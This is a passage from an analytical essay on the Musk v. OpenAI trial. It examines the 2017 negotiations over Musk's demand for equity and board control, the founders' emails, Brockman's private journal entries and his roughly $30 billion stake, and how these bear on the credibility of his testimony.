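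A majority of 51.20% is also thin. Issuing new shares to other people equal to 2.4% of the existing total would have reduced Musk's stake to half. Selling outside investors a tenth of the enlarged company would have reduced it to 46%. Raising hundreds of millions of dollars would probably have ended his majority quickly, unless he bought most of the new shares himself. His testimony that his majority would have shrunk over time is therefore reasonable as a claim about his shareholding.

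### Three board seats or four

A majority of the shares was on offer, but the founders still had to agree on the board. In their texts of 4 September, Brockman and Zilis tried to work out what a percentage of the shares would entitle anyone to, since under the proposal "all the power rests with the board". Musk would always have had three seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more.

Sutskever then suggested a board with three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, so neither Musk nor the other founders could have imposed a decision. In an email early on 13 September, Musk asked for the right to appoint four of the seven directors, through a first round of investment in which he would hold a large majority. Holders of common stock would elect the other three, and he expected those seats to go to the other founders.

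The argument over one seat was about whether Musk could outvote the others. Musk himself wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." OpenAI's lawyers and posts often quote the first half of that sentence.

The rest of the email partly supports the second half. Musk wanted the board to grow to about 12 people, and probably to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". His four seats would have been a third of a 12-member board and a quarter of a 16-member one, and he called a quarter his "min comfort level". He also accepted that he and the other founders, with seven votes out of 16, should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed them. Someone seeking permanent personal control would have had little reason to propose this.

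But Musk also wanted to require all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member. On a board of seven, that means six votes, including at least three of Musk's four appointees. The other side would have needed two more directors to outvote his appointees, and any two of those appointees could have blocked both additions and kept him in control for as long as he liked.

This helps to reconcile the two men's testimony. Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk, and Brockman said that Musk would decide when to give up control. Under the September terms, Musk's share of the company would have fallen as it raised money, but his majority on the board would have lasted until his own appointees agreed to end it. Investors would probably have demanded board seats, and Musk may not have thought the rule through, since he said he was "super tired" when he wrote the email.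 But the rule still gave him the choice Brockman described.

### The b-corp call and Musk's new company

OpenAI published notes, probably taken by Brockman, from a September 2017 call in which Musk, Brockman and Sutskever planned the new company. According to the notes, Musk called it his "top priority" for the coming weeks. He wanted to turn the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a b-corp, a C corp or something similar, without losing the "moral high ground". Sutskever was less keen on running an ordinary company alongside the nonprofit, because the company would not be "beholden" to the mission, and he preferred a new entity that would be. Musk agreed that this sounded better and said the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". He promised to look into b-corps the next day.

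Musk's own messages support the notes, which are one side's account rather than a recording. He texted Zilis and others that they should "get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp", as he had promised Brockman and Sutskever. On 15 September, on Musk's instructions, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation in Delaware called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described this registration as Musk starting to carry out his plan for sole control. His text to Zilis suggests a more ordinary step, since he had told Brockman and Sutskever that he would set up the company and did so while they were still negotiating over who would run it. The registration is good evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit, but not of how much control he wanted. The founders never moved OpenAI's work into the company.

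Musk's lawyers quoted the call notes differently. In a court filing that OpenAI reproduced in its January 2026 post, they wrote that Musk had required any new company to serve the nonprofit's mission and had wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". "Remain" changes the meaning, because in the notes Musk was describing what OpenAI should become. Just before this, the lawyers acknowledged that the founders had discussed creating a for-profit arm.

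OpenAI also overstates its case when it writes, in its commentary on the notes, that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Musk said only that the nonprofit should survive in some form. The published notes don't cover how much of the company the nonprofit would own or whether it would have control, and those questions are central to a lawsuit about a charity's assets.

### "Honest Thoughts"

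On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They told Musk that the current structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but had shown during the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. They shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it seemed to them a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

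The email confirms several parts of Brockman's testimony almost word for word. Brockman told the jury that Musk had said people needed to know Musk was in charge. In the 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that he had asked to be chief executive so that everybody would know "you are the one who is in charge", even though he said he hated the job. Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so threatening to leave would no longer restrain him.

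In the email, Brockman and Sutskever were more generous about Musk's intentions than Brockman was in his testimony. They accepted that Musk intended at the time to give up control, but they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary" and objected to a structure that would let him change his mind.

The email also makes their refusal look less like a long-held principle. They wrote it a day after considering their "final commitment" to the deal, and OpenAI concedes that they came close to accepting Musk's terms. They admitted that they had been ready to "sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug" while Altman stood his ground. They explained that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions and had thought their equity was good enough. The admission damages Brockman because Musk accused him of putting money before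 the charity. But Brockman made it voluntarily, and in the same email he and Sutskever offered to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable" if that would keep Musk involved.

They also criticized Altman, writing that they could not fully trust his judgement, didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and wondered whether AGI was really his main motivation. Brockman's testimony was mostly about the danger of Musk running the company, but in September 2017 he had doubts about both Musk and Altman.

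Musk replied within about ten minutes, going by the timestamps, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. He then added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

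Musk's lawyers can fairly point to this reply, since it suggests that he thought of his gifts as money for a charity and resented the idea of funding a start-up. However, he had registered a for-profit company five days earlier, so he seems to have objected to funding a start-up that the others would run. OpenAI's counterclaims describe him as "incensed" by the email. Musk has since denied being "incensed" over the dispute about control, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026).

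### The request to "commit" to the nonprofit

After the talks collapsed, Zilis told Musk that Altman was "great with keeping the non-profit". She wrote that Brockman and Sutskever were also willing to keep it, but knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't leave to do something else. Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, she wrote, and planned to take ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. Altman had also told her that Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in the effective altruism movement, disliked the move to a for-profit and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

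In a September 2017 email, Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge cited this email when she sent the case to trial, along with a private note from November in which Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. Musk could reasonably have taken the email as an assurance, although it relayed Brockman's view second-hand and described a preference rather than a promise.

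Musk sent his terms in early October, again through Zilis. They were the three conditions Brockman listed in court. OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever considered them but never accepted them, because they doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money and Musk would have remained free to start a competitor.

The condition against recruiting OpenAI's staff was rather one-sided. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever not to take people elsewhere in the same month that he sent the "no problem" email letting Neuralink, one of his own companies, recruit from OpenAI.

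OpenAI also says Zilis raised the possibility of trying again for a b-corp with Musk in six to nine months, once Tesla had increased Model 3 production. OpenAI has not published a message confirming this. If it is true, Musk wanted the others to commit to a nonprofit that he was prepared to reconsider the following year.

### Tesla and "certain failure"

According to OpenAI, Musk proposed in late 2017 that OpenAI become part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion and more to follow. He already ran Tesla, so this would have given him control of OpenAI's work without further argument over board seats. In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission.

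Musk returned to the idea in January 2018, writing to the others on the 31st that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He named two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". Expanding OpenAI, he wrote, would require far more donations and a more credible board. He also rejected the plan to sell a cryptocurrency, which OpenAI says he had supported two weeks earlier. OpenAI's 2024 post summarises the email in more definite terms than Musk used, as a warning that OpenAI would fail unless it merged with Tesla.

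Karpathy, who by then worked at Tesla, made the clearer case for Tesla. After Musk forwarded him the exchange, he replied that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google on its existing funding. He thought that becoming a for-profit could attract investment, but that building a product from scratch would distract OpenAI from research. The most promising option, he wrote, was to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, agreeing that only Tesla could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought even Tesla's chance of success was small.

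In the counterclaims, OpenAI's lawyers described Musk's Tesla proposal as a "for-profit pivot" that would use Tesla as a "cash cow". Both phrases are Karpathy's, but he used "for-profit pivot" for an alternative to the merger that he thought less promising. OpenAI is right that Musk wanted the merger, since he endorsed Karpathy's conclusion, but its lawyers quoted the exchange about as loosely as Musk's lawyers quoted the call notes.

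Brockman's reply to the "certain failure" email is probably the most useful document for Musk in OpenAI's 2024 post. Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and wrote that to keep it, "we must" try "our best to remain a non-profit". OpenAI's narration quotes a different part of the email, about expanding OpenAI. Brockman also told Musk that there was a "very large appetite for investments", as opposed to donations, and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. Musk therefore had some warning that the idea of a for-profit might return, although Brockman said in the same email that they should try to avoid one.

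Other emails support Brockman's account of why Musk left. In November 2018, Musk told Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to find the resources to counter Google and had decided to try through Tesla instead. Brockman testified that Musk gave OpenAI a "zero percent chance" when he resigned in February 2018. In an email ten months after resigning, Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in execution and resources. The subject line was "I feel I should reiterate", so he had probably said something similar before.

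### The $80 billion figure

The $80 billion figure doesn't appear in the 2017 emails and texts that OpenAI published and that Field listed, or in the published extracts from Brockman's notes. It could still appear in unreleased pages.

OpenAI gave the $80 billion figure at least three times before the trial, always in its own words. In December 2024 it wrote that Musk had said on a call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate that much for a city on Mars. It repeated the claim in its April 2025 counterclaims and in January 2026, when it added that Musk had surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. The figure therefore predates Brockman's testimony, but these statements aren't independent support for it, because they came from the company he helps to run and he may well have been their source. The setting also differs slightly, since OpenAI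 originally described a call, whereas Brockman told the jury about an intense meeting, according to Cyprus Mail's *Musk wanted 80 billion to colonise Mars* (2026).

The nearest thing to a record from the time is a line in Brockman's journal for 6 November 2017. After a conversation with Zilis, he wrote that Musk was not going to risk his own money and was "not going to give up on mars". Brockman wrote this long before the lawsuit, and it connects Musk's money with Mars, but it doesn't mention $80 billion or a plan to pay for a city there with OpenAI shares.

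The $80 billion was at least eight times what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost. A 51% stake would be worth that much if the company were valued at $157 billion and issued no more shares. If it had twice sold a fifth of itself to new investors, Musk's stake would have fallen to about 33%, and the company would have had to be worth about $245 billion. A plan to pay for Mars would explain why Musk insisted on 50% to 60% of the equity, but not why he wanted a fourth board seat, which added nothing to the value of his shares.

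SpaceX's award of shares to Musk in January 2026, which depends partly on a Mars colony, cannot show what he wanted OpenAI's shares for in 2017. SpaceX's board agreed to the award more than eight years after the talks at OpenAI, and it concerns shares in a different company. It is good evidence that Musk wants to build a Mars colony now. OpenAI did not base its story about Mars on the award, because it had published the story 13 months earlier. Musk's interest in Mars was not a secret, though. OpenAI says a former associate of his brought it up in 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever were checking his references.

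## Brockman's private journal and his $30 billion stake

The emails from 2017 support much of what Brockman told the jury about control, so Musk's lawyers attacked him on other grounds. In his private journal from the same months, Brockman wrote about making a billion dollars, about getting away from Musk, and about being unable to say he was committed to the nonprofit. He later received a stake in the for-profit that is now worth almost $30 billion. Molo questioned him about the journal and the stake on his first day as a witness.

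### A private journal in a public trial

Brockman told the jury that he started the journal in 2010, five years before he helped found OpenAI. The Information describes it as digital. Rubinowitz (2026), in *The OpenAI trial and the end of 'informal' communications*, calls it handwritten, but this is probably a mistake, because the extracts OpenAI published look hastily typed, mostly in lower case. According to Lopatto (2026), Brockman described the journal as a stream of thought, with disorganised notes that sometimes contradicted each other. *OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court* reports that he said it was not a straightforward log of what he did or felt.

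Brockman also used the journal to take notes on meetings and calls, so single lines are easy to misread. In the entry for 6 November 2017, for example, "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions" refers to Musk, because Brockman was writing down Musk's complaint about OpenAI's other donors.

Musk's lawyers obtained the journal through discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must give the other relevant documents. Parts of it became public in January 2026, when Gonzalez Rogers quoted it in her order sending the case to trial. OpenAI acknowledged that the notes were real but accused Musk of picking out snippets. In March, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give portions of the journal to newspapers and authors who are suing the company for copyright infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

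Brockman said seeing the journal in court was "very painful." He said he had never meant the world to read it, but that he was not ashamed of anything in it.

A private note is usually better evidence of what someone was thinking than testimony given nearly nine years later, because the writer had nobody to impress. It is weaker evidence of what he decided, because people who think on paper write down options they later reject, and Brockman seems to have done this a lot.

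### "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Two of the lines that Musk's lawyers used most come from the same passage. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," Brockman wrote. He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He added that they truly had a chance to make this happen, then wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported that he also thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

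Reports disagree about when Brockman wrote the billion-dollar entry. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026), reported from the courtroom, dates it to 21 August 2018. The year must be a mistake, since Musk had left OpenAI six months earlier and no longer had terms on offer. Local News Matters and The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* both date the entry to August 2017, so 21 August 2017 is the most likely date. Fortune says September 2017, but it may have conflated the entry with a separate one about Musk that The Wall Street Journal dates to that month.

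Brockman probably wrote the passage before anyone reassured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, even if Fortune has the right month. Atkins (2026) reported in *What Will Take Me To $1B?* that Brockman asked himself the question just days after giving Musk that assurance. That would look very bad for him, but it doesn't fit the other evidence. On 21 August the founders were openly negotiating over shares in a for-profit. The assurances in the published record came after those talks collapsed on 20 September, when Musk withdrew his terms, and Brockman was still weighing those terms when he wrote the passage.

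Molo argued that Brockman was plotting to get rich when he should have been finding money for the charity. Brockman said the passage was about "a fork in the road". The founders could accept Musk's terms and let him take charge, or refuse, in which case he would leave to start his own AI company and they would start theirs. Molo asked the judge to strike this answer, and she refused. According to TechCrunch, Brockman also said he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life, and that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

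In his deposition (sworn questioning by the other side's lawyers before trial), Brockman said he started thinking about the figure because the founders might create a for-profit, according to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reported that he called becoming a billionaire a secondary motivation but said "it definitely mattered" to him.

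Brockman's explanation answers the accusation of a secret plot well, since Musk was bargaining for shares in the same company at the same time. It still leaves the impression that Brockman cared about getting rich, which he didn't really try to dispel. OpenAI seems to have found the passage awkward too. Its January post quoted the November entry at length but, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, did not address these lines.

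Musk's terms would have made it harder for Brockman to become a billionaire. With a quarter of the shares, as in the equal split that Altman had discussed that month, Brockman would have been a billionaire once the company was worth $4 billion. With the 11.01% that he and Sutskever proposed for him in September, the company would have had to be worth about $9.1 billion. Both figures ignore shares sold to later investors. Brockman therefore had a financial reason to resist Musk as well as the principled one he gave the jury. Refusing was also risky, because it meant losing OpenAI's biggest donor and best-known name.

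Tom's Hardware took the line about getting "out from Elon" as a sign that Brockman wanted to be rid of Musk and convert OpenAI without him. Brockman's explanation fits the passage better, since he was considering whether he and the others should leave Musk and build something of their own. Musk suggested much the same thing that August, when he told Zilis to encourage Brockman and Sutskever to "go start a company".

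### The entry for 6 November 2017

By November the talks had failed and Musk had stopped his quarterly donations. He had asked the others to commit to the nonprofit on his conditions, and he was urging them to move OpenAI's work to Tesla. On 6 November Brockman wrote a long journal entry, partly before and partly after a meeting with Musk, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's published extracts from the entry, which became Exhibit 161, have gaps, but they show the order in which he wrote the disputed lines.

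They begin with notes of a conversation in which Altman said he would like Musk to stay on board and did not want to "go to war" with him. But Altman cared more about keeping Brockman and Sutskever motivated, and told them that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp". Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be content with a nonprofit. After he and Sutskever had breakfast together, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp."

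Musk's lawyers quoted that conclusion in a court filing as evidence of secret plans. They left out Sutskever's remark that he could be happy in a nonprofit. Further on, Brockman wrote that a b-corp would have been their first choice but that they still liked the nonprofit better than joining Tesla, and he ranked three ways forward:

1. a b-corp with an "appropriate control structure";
2. a nonprofit with a lot of funding;
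3. quitting to do "our own thing".

OpenAI says the preference for a b-corp was no secret, because Brockman and Sutskever had shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. Musk knew they had wanted a for-profit in the summer, when he wanted one too, but OpenAI has not published a message from November in which they told him it was still their first choice.

### "Cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"

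In the next disputed passage, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that he didn't want to say it. If they were doing a b-corp three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers introduced these sentences in the filing by saying that Brockman had privately fretted about concealing the founders' plans. Molo similarly suggested to the jury that Brockman and Altman were committing themselves to the nonprofit in front of Musk while privately looking for a way out.

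The lawyers' quotation stops just before Brockman worked out what to tell Musk instead. "Statement must be, right now we have these concerns," he wrote, then noted that they wanted to see how much money they could raise. He thought they would need at most $150 million for 2018. He also hoped two upcoming projects, a robot hand and a five-a-side version of the Dota program, would put them in a "totally diff world".

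With those lines restored, Brockman seems to be preparing for a difficult meeting and looking for something true to say that fell short of a promise. OpenAI gives the same explanation, saying that he and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to accept Musk's conditions and later create a for-profit without his approval. Brockman told the jury that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The passage supports him on that point better than any other document from 2017, even though Musk's lawyers made it famous.

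### "The true answer is that we want him out"

A few lines later, Brockman wrote that they were in a "great position of power" that could disappear quickly. He also wrote that he was "not feeling so great about all of this" and that "the true answer is that we want him out".

The line fit Molo's argument that the founders wanted to push out their benefactor so they could have a for-profit to themselves. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever decided against removing Musk from the board because, although removing him felt right for the mission, it felt wrong personally. OpenAI adds that Musk seemed likely to start a competitor at Tesla whatever they did, and that his departure would have ended the deadlock over control. In the same entry, Brockman wrote that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to persuade him to stay.

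The line's meaning is in little doubt, because Brockman wanted Musk gone and did not deny it in court. Wanting a difficult colleague to leave is not a breach of trust. The phrase "true answer" is more awkward for him, because he had shortly before drafted a statement for Musk about fundraising concerns and left out that he and Sutskever wanted Musk to leave.

### "Wrong to steal the non-profit"

Near the end of the published extracts, after the meeting with Musk, Brockman recorded that Musk doubted anyone would give OpenAI the $10 billion it said it would need. Musk had still been "super supportive" of the others trying to raise money and offered to give donors any title they liked, even if that diminished his own. Brockman thought it was "definitely the best this meeting could have gone" and was pleased to have a goal.

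Brockman then wrote that he had also realised it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by turning it into a b-corp and leaving him out. He wrote that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and added that Musk was "really not an idiot".

In his journal, Brockman described stealing the nonprofit as something he thought he should not do, and Molo argued that he later did it anyway. Rubinowitz reports in the column that Brockman wrote he "was wrong" to steal it, as though he were confessing to something he had already done.

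Brockman's explanation that he was writing about removing Musk from the board is only partly convincing. The rest of the entry shows that he was thinking about this that day. But the sentence is about converting the nonprofit into a b-corp without Musk, and voting him off the board would only have been a step towards that. Brockman seems to have meant both, and to have thought that doing them together would be wrong.

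OpenAI created a for-profit without Musk in March 2019. Whether this was what Brockman had called morally bankrupt depends on how much had changed since the journal entry. Musk had by then resigned, without being voted out. OpenAI also says that as he left, he supported its leaders' search for their own way to raise billions. The 2019 company was a subsidiary of the nonprofit, which continued to exist, whereas the journal entry was about converting the nonprofit itself. Musk's side can answer that the staff and most of the technology still moved to the new company, and that he might not have resigned so quietly if he had known what Brockman wanted.

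### What the founders told Musk and what they left out

The main dispute over the November entry is whether the founders gave Musk a promise they did not mean or declined to give one because it would have been a lie. According to Fortune, Brockman and Altman assured Musk at the meeting on 6 November that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and Brockman then wrote that he could not say they were committed. If events happened in that order, Brockman deceived Musk and privately admitted it almost immediately afterward.

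OpenAI's extracts suggest the opposite order. The line about commitment comes well before the notes of what Musk said, and is followed directly by the wording of a statement Brockman had yet to make. Judging by the published text, Brockman was explaining to himself why he should not make the promise. OpenAI chose the extracts and marked a cut between the two parts, so the complete entry could change this reading.

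After the line about wanting Musk out and before the meeting, Brockman wrote that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit without "a very nasty fight". He expected that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". By his account, the dishonesty would be not telling Musk that they still wanted a for-profit "just without him". "Correctly" is the most damaging word in the entry because Brockman was agreeing in advance with the accusation Musk would make.

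Brockman and Sutskever may then have told Musk everything at the meeting, but the published notes don't show it. The notes cover Musk's views on fundraising, his help with it and his doubts, and end with everyone apparently agreeing to try to raise money for the nonprofit. Musk probably left believing that the others wanted this to succeed, which they did, though it was their second choice.

Musk also received assurances from other people. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), Gonzalez Rogers pointed before the trial to Altman's statements that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. She also found that a jury could read Brockman's notes in more than one way. Brockman could have been careful to tell the truth himself while knowing that Altman's statements gave Musk a different impression.

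OpenAI did not form a b-corp within the three months mentioned in Brockman's journal entry. It announced its for-profit sixteen months after he wrote the entry. But the founders returned to the idea much sooner, in January 2018, when they considered a cryptocurrency sale that would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI says Musk agreed to that plan at first, and if so, the founders were not hiding it from him.

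The timing of Musk's donations also matters to the lawsuit. He made his last quarterly payment months before 6 November, so nothing the founders said or concealed that day could have persuaded him to make those payments. However, he kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020, and concealment could have affected that. The journal is therefore stronger evidence of how the founders treated Musk after the quarrel than of the terms on which he gave most of the money.

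### A stake for which Brockman paid nothing

In the 2017 talks, the founders had expected to pay for at least part of their equity, but Brockman got his without paying. He testified that his stake was worth more than $20 billion and perhaps as much as $30 billion, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Most reports used the higher figure. Park (2026), in *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*, put his fortune at $25.5 billion in September, more than Altman's. At an $850 billion valuation, a $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of the company, less than a third of the share he was ready to accept in September 2017.

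Molo connected the stake to the journal by asking Brockman why, if a billion dollars would have been enough, he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. He also had Brockman confirm that he owed the nonprofit a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put its interests ahead of his own. Lopatto wrote that Molo kept asking the question about the $29 billion for about five minutes. Brockman eventually conceded that he had not given the money back. Sherwood News reported that he also said he had asked Altman how to donate.

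His other answers were about how OpenAI had grown:

- **The timing.** He said he received the stake in 2018, long before ChatGPT, when there was no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). WIRED dates it to 2019, when OpenAI created the for-profit.
- **The work.** He said that he and others had built the company through "blood, sweat and tears" in the years after Musk left.
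- **The nonprofit's own stake.** He valued it at more than $150 billion in one answer and as much as $200 billion in another, whereas donors had given the nonprofit less than $150 million.

The point about timing is fair, since in 2018 Musk himself gave OpenAI no chance of success. But a year earlier, Brockman had thought about how to reach a billion dollars, so he must have considered a large fortune at least possible. SiliconANGLE reports that he said the founders had agreed "from the beginning" on a for-profit arm that served the public good. If he meant 2015, this conflicts with his own testimony that the first proposal for a for-profit came in August 2017.

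Molo compared Brockman to a bank robber who plays down a theft because there is more money left in the vault, Random Chaos reported. The comparison assumes that Brockman's shares belonged to the nonprofit, which the lawsuit was supposed to establish. Brockman's defence is also incomplete, because the nonprofit's stake being worth five to seven times as much as his doesn't show that it received a fair share in return for its staff and technology. A smaller allocation to the founders might have left the nonprofit with more, but no allocation at all might have left it with less, because employees hold about a quarter of the company and many could have earned equity elsewhere.

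The question about the $29 billion was probably more effective as theatre than as an argument. Brockman had asked what would take him to a billion d, and had not promised to limit himself to that amount. But according to its founding documents, OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and he could not easily reconcile his fortune with those words in front of a jury. A gift of $29 billion would have increased the nonprofit's holdings by 15% to 20%.

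### The $100,000 he did not give

Molo also produced a 2015 email in which Brockman asked Marissa Mayer, then chief executive of Yahoo, for a donation. Brockman named Musk and other well-known donors, said Altman was giving $10 million and wrote that he would give $100,000 himself, but he never did. Molo asked, "You lied?" and Brockman disputed the word. In his deposition, Brockman had said he didn't believe Altman had given the $10 million either.

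Brockman may not have been lying when he made the pledge, but he used it to persuade someone else to give, and he has had the money to keep it for years. The pledged sum is tiny beside $30 billion, but his failure to give it damages him in a way the journal does not, because no missing context would explain it. TechCrunch noted that he gave $25 million to a political group supporting President Trump, though this did not come up at the trial.

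Molo contrasted this with what Musk had done. Brockman agreed that Musk had helped with work visas and made calls to persuade recruits to join. In June 2017, Brockman had thanked Musk for approaching Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about access to 10,000 of Nvidia's graphics chips. Molo asked whether Nadella would have taken a call from Brockman. Molo also showed a photograph of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, delivering a computer to OpenAI, and asked whether Huang could have picked Brockman "out of a crowd of two".

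Brockman's account of Sutskever's recruitment differed somewhat in emphasis between his deposition and the trial. In the deposition, he credited Musk with helping to convince Sutskever to leave Google. At the trial, he presented himself as the person who finally got Sutskever to leave. Both could be true, but he told the jury more about his own part than about Musk's.

### Shares in OpenAI's business partners

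Brockman also owns parts of companies that do business with OpenAI. Lopatto listed four from his financial disclosures: Cerebras, the chip company that the founders considered merging with OpenAI in 2017; CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; Stripe, the payments company where he used to work; and Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion.

Molo concentrated on Cerebras. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of chips from it, and the deal raised Cerebras's valuation to $23 billion. Molo asked whether the deal had made Brockman's shares more valuable, and Brockman admitted it was possible. He said he had taken part in OpenAI's discussions about Cerebras and CoreWeave and believed he had disclosed his stakes to Zilis when she was on the board, but he had no proof that he had told Musk.

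The disclosure to Zilis isn't enough, because she left the board in March 2023, more than two and a half years before the chip deal. The directors at the time of the deal also needed to know about his shares. They may well have known, since the holdings appear on his disclosure forms. The lack of proof that he told Musk matters less, because Musk left the board in 2018 and had no say over these deals.

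Brockman also had an older financial tie to Altman, which bears more directly on the 2017 quarrel. When he joined OpenAI, part of his pay was a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, a private firm that manages one person's or family's wealth. He had this stake when he had to choose between Musk and Altman as chief executive in the 2017 negotiations. Brockman testified that Musk did not know about it at first, and that he and Altman told Musk that year when Musk asked. It is unclear whether Musk learned of it before or after they fell out. Despite the tie, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in "Honest Thoughts" that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement.

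### How Brockman came across

Reporters disliked how Brockman answered Molo's questions more than what he said. The Verge's *OpenAI's president does 'all the things,' except answer a question* called the journal the strongest witness for Musk so far, with Brockman "a close second". Brockman corrected Molo for skipping words like "a" and "the" when reading documents aloud, and often asked to see passages in context. Lopatto thought this quibbling did not help him recover from journal entries that made him look unreliable. She found him "pretty level" when Molo first raised the billion-dollar line, but nervous and unconvincing about the $29 billion.

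Brockman's request for context was reasonable, given how much the missing lines change the November entry, but correcting an article was not worth the irritation it caused. He also told the court, "I still don't understand what I am being sued for." Molo used this to argue that Brockman did not see the gap between OpenAI's mission and his own idea of what was permissible. Molo also asked several times whether breaking his pledge and then acquiring almost $30 billion made Brockman "morally bankrupt", a phrase from the journal. Brockman said he didn't think so.

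Local News Matters described Brockman as generally calm and precise. WIRED found him "almost robotic" with Molo and much livelier when OpenAI's lawyer asked about the company's early days. Lopatto's assessment is more useful because she judged his answers individually. She was willing to believe that the "steal" line was about removing Musk from the board, but was less persuaded by his claim that another line, "making the money for us sounds great and all", was about unsuccessful fundraising.

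A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that the trial had produced no "smoking-gun" document. Gonzalez Rogers said the case depended on whom the jurors believed.

### Brockman's motives and Musk's demand

Brockman wanted to be rich and testified that this mattered to him. He also wanted a for-profit more than he told Musk in November 2017. Neither fact counts against his account of Musk's demand for control, because a man who hoped to make a billion dollars would have noticed if a partner insisted on running the company, and might have cared more because of the money.

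The journal supports him on this point. In the passage about the billion dollars, he wondered whether he would choose Musk as "glorious leader" and worried about losing the ability to choose. In November, his first preference was a b-corp with an "appropriate control structure". He wrote both lines for himself, years before the lawsuit, and they show that he worried about control as well as money. His testimony focused on control, but the two lines don't establish how much each concern mattered to him.

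Musk's side can fairly say that Brockman's refusal was less noble than he made it sound. But Musk was open to the same charge of self-interest. In 2017 he was asking for more than half of the company, and by Brockman's account he had a use in mind for $80 billion. If wanting a fortune from a for-profit OpenAI betrayed the charity, Musk was prepared to betray it on a larger scale. Otherwise, the billion-dollar line in Brockman's journal is embarrassing but not wrongful.

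Brockman's stake is a better reason to be cautious about his testimony in 2026 than about his motives in 2017. Musk was asking the court to take away Brockman's job and equity, so Brockman could have lost close to $30 billion. That gave him a strong incentive to remember Musk as more threatening, or greedier, than he was. This incentive matters least for his account of Musk's demand for control, which Musk put in writing himself, and most for his accounts of the $80 billion and the scene with the painting.

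## What Musk, Zilis, Altman and Sutskever said about the same events

Four other people who took part in the 2017 talks testified: Musk from 28 to 30 April, Zilis on 6 May, Sutskever on 11 May and Altman on 12 May. Their testimony about the talks mostly concerns control of OpenAI. The trial coverage doesn't report any of them confirming or denying the two parts of Brockman's story that rest on his word, the $80 billion for Mars and his fear that Musk would hit him.

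### What Musk conceded about control

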